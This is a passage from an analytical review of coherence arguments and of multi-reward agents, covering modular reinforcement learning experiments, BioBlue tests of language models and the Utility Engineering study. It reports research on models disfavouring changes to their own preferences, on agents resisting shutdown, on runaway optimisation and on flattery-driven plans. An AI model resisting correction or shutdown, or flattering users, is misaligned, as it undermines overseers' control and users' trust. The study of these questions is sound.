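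One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by accepting a version that allows only evening visits. It now pays $6 for something that looks worse than the original. The program has a reason to change if it wants a good membership and low costs but weighs them differently each time, although we could instead say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

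Grace also describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy where it is. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. We would expect the second car to move eventually. This couple is like Wentworth's committee, and Grace expects them to reach an agreement. Wentworth and Lorell would expect the same.

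She thinks that reform would usually leave an agent with a tidier version of what it already wanted. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball. She expects it to settle on a rate of about 12, not to develop an unrelated new desire. It would then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively.

The range from 10 to 15 looks more like a gap than a cycle, though. A trader might sell the creature a red ball for 14 blue ones and buy it back for 11, leaving it with 3 fewer blue balls. If the creature followed Thornley's rule, it would refuse to sell at 11 because it had already turned down keeping all its blue balls, so it could keep its range of acceptable prices without losing anything. But in a busy market it would have to remember many refusals, and a fixed price would be much easier. That gives Grace's argument some force for agents with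 poor memories.

She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. People still make the choices in Allais's puzzle, for example. An agent without anything like preferences might not be under this pressure at all.

Another forum contributor argued in 2023 that strong coherence is unnatural for minds that learn. The contributor called an agent strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximise one fixed utility function over states of the world. On this view, learning produces many separate values, each active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. A person might be competitive at work and generous at home because she learned different habits in each place. She wouldn't want to become a strict maximiser, because that would destroy most of what she now values. The contributor said they would refuse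 a pill that had this effect.

A reader replied that coherence can spread without any such pill. If some parts of a mind work together while others get in each other's way, the cooperating parts will achieve more and may win over the rest. The contributor answered that which parts are strongest depends on the situation, so no fixed weights could combine them. But the contributor admitted to wanting a pill that would weaken one desire that interfered with more important aims. That would be a small step towards coherence, and people take similar steps whenever they try to break a habit. Someone could take many such steps and still have values that depend on where she is.

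The two sides also discussed a survey in which experts rated the intelligence and coherence of various creatures and organisations. The more intelligent ones tended to be rated less coherent, with a single ant near the top for coherence and humans near the bottom. This seems to count against the idea that capable agents become coherent, but the reader thought the experts had confused coherence with simplicity. An ant's behaviour is easy to summarise because it does only a few things, but it may keep doing them when circumstances change and they no longer work. A human has more goals and can find new ways to reach them. The survey is therefore weak evidence until people agree on how to measure coherence in creatures with different numbers of goals.

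More recent replies have moved away from the theorems. Thornley now regards gaps in preferences as useful. If an AI system with complete preferences finds running and shutting down exactly equally good, any small advantage on one side gives it a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it. A gap would make the system less sensitive to small advantages. In May 2026, another writer argued that an agent can be impossible to exploit and still care about very little. For example, a chess program that considers only legal moves plays superbly without trying to control anything beyond the board. The writer's view is that we should ask which agents people will find easiest to train and most want to use. Bales similarly suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that the goals an agent will develop sometimes matter more than how we formally model its decisions.

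People probably face more pressure to choose coherently when they make a choice often. Someone who buys bread and juice every day has many chances to notice that she is wasting money, and older children do choose more consistently than younger ones. But hardly anyone switches back and forth between being a monk and being a soldier, paying a fee each time. A person could therefore learn to make consistent trade-offs between groceries but never have a reason to decide which of those two lives is better.

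## What artificial agents with one reward or several have shown

Researchers can give one simulated agent a single reward and another a separate reward for each need, such as hunger or thirst, to study whether combining needs changes what an agent chooses. They can't combine a person's needs in this way.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two such agents on a grid with four resources, one concentrated in each corner. Each agent's body had four variables, such as water and sugar. Each variable rose when the agent stood near the matching resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 at every step. All four started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. A variable at 5 would fall to zero in 1,250 steps, so the agent had to keep travelling between the corners. It could see only a block of nine squares and had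 30,000 steps to learn its way around.

Both agents learned with neural networks, which are programs trained by adjusting numbers, about 1.09 million in each agent. The single-reward agent had one network, and its reward was the fall in a drive that combined all four shortfalls. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one variable. Each network scored the four possible moves, and the agent added up the scores for each move and took the one with the highest total. For example, if the water network gave 5 to north and 3 to east, and the sugar network gave 0 to north and 4 to east, the totals from these two networks alone would be 5 for north and 7 for east, so the agent would go east.

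A learner that always takes the move it rates highest may never discover a better one, so programmers usually make it move at random for a while. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single-reward agent did better with more random movement, but the modular agent needed hardly any to do at least as well as the best single-reward agents. The team attributes this to the agent's separate needs, since pursuing one leads it to explore in ways that help it learn about the others. When the agent heads for water, its sugar network learns about places that the agent would not have visited for sugar.

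Halfway through another test, the team fixed one variable at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. Over 50 runs, the modular agent generally kept its other three variables steady, while the single-reward agent's drifted from their set points and did not clearly recover.

The same group's *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to various simulated worlds. Modular agents again explored without prompting, and they coped better with change and with a growing number of needs. The group suggested that this might be why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves".

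### Whether the agents had different goals

Both agents are in their best possible state when all four variables are at their set points, so the modular agent may simply have been better at learning to pursue the same goal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes the result this way, as a gain in efficiency.

But the two agents in the 2022 experiment did not have quite the same goal. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four variables from their set points, the single-reward agent's drive was

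D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴).

Each module applied the same formula to its own variable alone, which gives d², so the modules' drives add up to d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄². The team measured success with a third formula, the sum of the distances themselves. The three formulas can rank the same two states differently.

| Distances from the set points | Single-reward agent's drive | Sum of the modules' drives | The team's measure |
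|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 12.7 | 18 | 6 |

The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the single-reward agent, because the team's measure was further from that agent's reward than from the modules' rewards. The single-reward agent's formula scores two medium shortfalls better than one large one, whereas the modules' formula and the team's measure both score the one large shortfall better.

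The formula matters more in the test that fixed one variable at 20, which is 15 above its set point and by itself gives a drive of 225. Suppose another variable is 2 short and the agent makes up the shortfall. Before the change, the single-reward agent would have earned 4 for this. Afterwards it earns √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − 225, or about 0.04, so it gets almost no reward for looking after its other needs. The modular agent's module for that need still earns 4. A single-reward agent that added up squares would also have earned 4, because the 225 would be in its drive both before and after, and would cancel. The modular agent's robustness may therefore depend a good deal on how the team combined the needs, and less on having several rewards. The explanation for its better exploration doesn't depend on the formula.

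Modular agents can also go wrong because each network estimates future rewards as though it alone would choose every later move. Suppose an agent can wait or move, γ is 0.9, and three different resources, each worth 10, lie one step away in three directions. If the agent waits, each network assumes that the next move will be to its own resource and gives waiting a score of 9, for a total of 27. If the agent goes to one resource, that network's score is 10, but the other two resources are now two steps away and add only 8.1 each, for a total of 26.2. The agent therefore waits, and because its situation hasn't changed, it keeps waiting. A learner with a single reward would not make this mistake once it had learned the correct values.

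The experiments give a plausible reason why evolution might have produced animals that learn about food and water separately, even if a single quantity could describe what is good for them. They are weaker evidence about whether such animals have a best state, because the modular agent had one and added up its networks' scores before every move.

### Language models that had to keep a balance

Roland Pihlakas has designed tests in which more is not always better. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced a set of grid worlds based on themes from biology and economics, including set points. He and Sruthi Susan Kuriakose later gave language models similar tasks without the grid.

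Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each model. In one task, the model had to keep two variables near a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. At each step it read the current levels, its rewards and the history of the trial, then replied with the amount to add to each variable. It earned 1 point for every unit it added. When a variable was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. It saw these rewards separately, without a total.

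Both models could usually regulate one variable. With two, they often did well for tens of steps and then pushed one variable far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini regulated both variables for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second after it was already too high, and left it 227 units above its target. In another, it raised the amount it added by 5 at a time until it was adding 325 in a single step. By then the variable was nearly 11,000 units too high, and the model gained 325 points for consumption but lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

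In a different task with no set points, the model could collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two goods. Each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before, and a separate penalty discouraged imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, shifted to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, then 8 and 2, and from the eleventh step collected only the first good. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. By the task's formula, this was worth about 254 points before the penalty, while 615 of each would have been worth about 337.

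Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that pursues one quantity at the expense of everything else. Their possible explanations also include self-imitation drift, in which a program continues a pattern in its own earlier replies. The steady increases look more like self-imitation drift. An agent maximising its total reward would have stopped adding to a variable that was reducing that reward by 110,000 points a step. Even an agent maximising only its consumption of the second resource would have had no reason to increase the amount by 5 at a time, since the rules allowed it to request a million at once.

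They also suggest that the models' training may have combined objectives in a weighted sum, which a model can often make large by pushing one objective as far as possible. They point out that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic combined helpfulness and harmlessness this way in 2022. However, this doesn't explain why the models kept a balance for so long before they lost it. To separate the explanations, researchers could show a model only the present levels and hide its earlier replies, which it doesn't need for these tasks. If the model then kept its balance, the more likely cause of the failure would be that models copy their earlier replies.

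It is also hard to tell how common the failures were. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked through the records by hand and published selected examples without failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in their own account of the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that some trials went well to the end, but models that lost their balance usually did not regain it. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped noticeably in the task with two goods but did not prevent every failure. Both models were small ones from 2024 and had to answer with bare numbers, so the results may not apply to the far more capable models released since.

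These trials show that a model can receive a list of rewards, each with sensible limits, and still behave in a way that serves none of them. They don't show that minds with several needs tend to end up maximising only one. The model also only read the rewards as text and wasn't trained on them, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent that learned from such rewards would do.

### Whether language models' choices fit one utility function

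Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and told each model to reply only with the letter of the one it preferred. They showed each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

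The team did not expect perfectly consistent answers. It gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates, and assumed that

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between two averages into a probability. If the parrot has an average of 1, another outcome has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, but this formula describes them all with 1,000 numbers. It could easily fail, so a good fit is informative.

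The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Larger models also made more decisive choices and had fewer circular preferences. An agent choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes would have circular preferences 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the largest models. The team could also estimate the utilities from the networks' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

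Other tests concerned risk and planning. Larger models gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their prizes, which is the value von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. Another test used simple situations that led to good or bad endings with different probabilities. The values larger models gave these situations were closer to what a single reward for the endings would imply, but the fit disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option to which they gave the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

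The team measured consistency directly, whereas the survey asked experts to rate ants and humans, so the team's result is better evidence that capable agents become more coherent. But the method is weak at testing completeness. As in the budget tests, the models had to choose every time, and if a model picked erratically between outcomes it could not compare, the formula would treat them as nearly equal. Slightly improving one outcome would help show whether the model valued the two equally or could not compare them. Decisive answers make gaps in a model's preferences less likely, but a model could also be decisive because it follows a simple rule about the wording.

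The answers to questions about money suggest another limit, which is that a utility function could fit a model's choices perfectly on any one day and still not fit its later ones. The team offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a curve on which a sum n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its face value, where k measures impatience, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better. A model that applied the curve afresh each time it chose would reverse some of its choices as the dates approached, as the woman with the snack and the meal did.

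Coherence arguments also concern series of choices, but Mazeika and colleagues sampled each answer separately. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models had trouble with sequences of choices, so a model might pass a test for circular preferences and still lose points steadily over a hundred steps.

It also isn't clear that the models became coherent for the reasons Katja Grace gave. She expected agents to reform after losing out, or designers and competition to favour the coherent ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models were more alike, and they suspect this is because the models trained on overlapping text. If so, larger models may simply be better at learning a ranking already present in what people write. That would explain the trend without any pressure from bad trades, but we still wouldn't know whether an individual writer has such a ranking.

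Larger models behaved less like people than smaller ones did when rating changes to their own preferences. Steven Byrnes noted that people usually accept that their goals will change, while a simple maximiser would resist. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and larger models tended to rate these futures lower the more strongly they held the preference. They add that this does not show models actively resisting such changes.

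### What several rewards offer a designer

Someone who builds an agent can choose how many rewards to give it, so which arrangement is safer is a separate question from which one describes people. Vamplew and his colleagues argued that a list of rewards makes trade-offs visible and lets people adjust them. For example, the driverless taxi that weighed speed, energy and near misses rejected the faster road, which scored 6 − 4 − 5 = −3. If the taxi has kept the three items separate, the engineer can double the value of time for a passenger who urgently needs a hospital. The faster road then scores 12 − 4 − 5 = 3, and the taxi takes it.

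The adjustment is more complicated when a decision affects many later ones. A taxi's estimate of how much energy it will use today depends on how it will drive for the rest of the day, and its driving changes with the weights. The taxi would have to learn new estimates when the weights change, or keep a set for each policy it might follow.

Byrnes has made a related proposal for interpretability, the effort to understand what goes on inside AI systems. If a program predicts each kind of reward separately, its designers can see which reward makes a plan attractive. Suppose an assistant program scores a plan 9, with 8 points from the user's expected approval and 1 from accuracy. Its designers would have good reason to check whether the plan was flattery. But the accuracy score is a prediction of the reward that graders gave for accuracy during training. If graders sometimes rewarded confident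 mistakes, a high score might partly reflect how confident an answer sounds.

Pihlakas makes a different argument for safety, based on set points. According to *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an agent with bounded goals has less to gain from extreme behaviour. Suppose an agent loses 100 points if it misses a target, and it already has a 99% chance of reaching it. Doing more can then gain it at most 1 point on average. An agent that wants as much as possible of something has no such limit. But if nothing else matters to the first agent, even that small gain is a reason to keep going, perhaps by hoarding supplies it will almost certainly never need. Having several needs would help, because hoarding would use up time and energy the agent needs for other things.

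Each of these designs still needs a rule to make the final choice. Dulberg and colleagues added up scores and suggested that another learning agent might adjust the weights as needs changed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend functions in which each extra unit of a good counts for less. For example, if each of two goods is worth the logarithm of its amount, 5 units of each are worth 3.2 in total, while 9 of one and 1 of the other are worth 2.2. The agent therefore prefers balance, but it still maximises a single utility function.

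A designer can instead set minimum requirements. *L3Ms* (2024) notes that people who train language models on several rewards usually find the weights by trial and error. If they want summaries of under 100 words, they try some weights, check the lengths and adjust. *L3Ms* proposes imposing such requirements directly. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much accuracy a shorter summary is worth, but does have to decide whether the limit applies to the average length or to every summary. A model could meet a limit on the average by alternating between summaries of 40 and 150 words, which average 95. A limit on every summary may force the model to leave out something important to save a single word.

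A rule for choosing therefore need not be a utility function, since vetoes and limits on averages also work. But an agent with vetoes might refuse exchanges that its owner would have made, and one with a limit on average risk might refuse a dangerous trip but agree to let a coin toss decide whether to take it. With fixed weights, the owner can at least work out in advance which exchanges the agent will accept.
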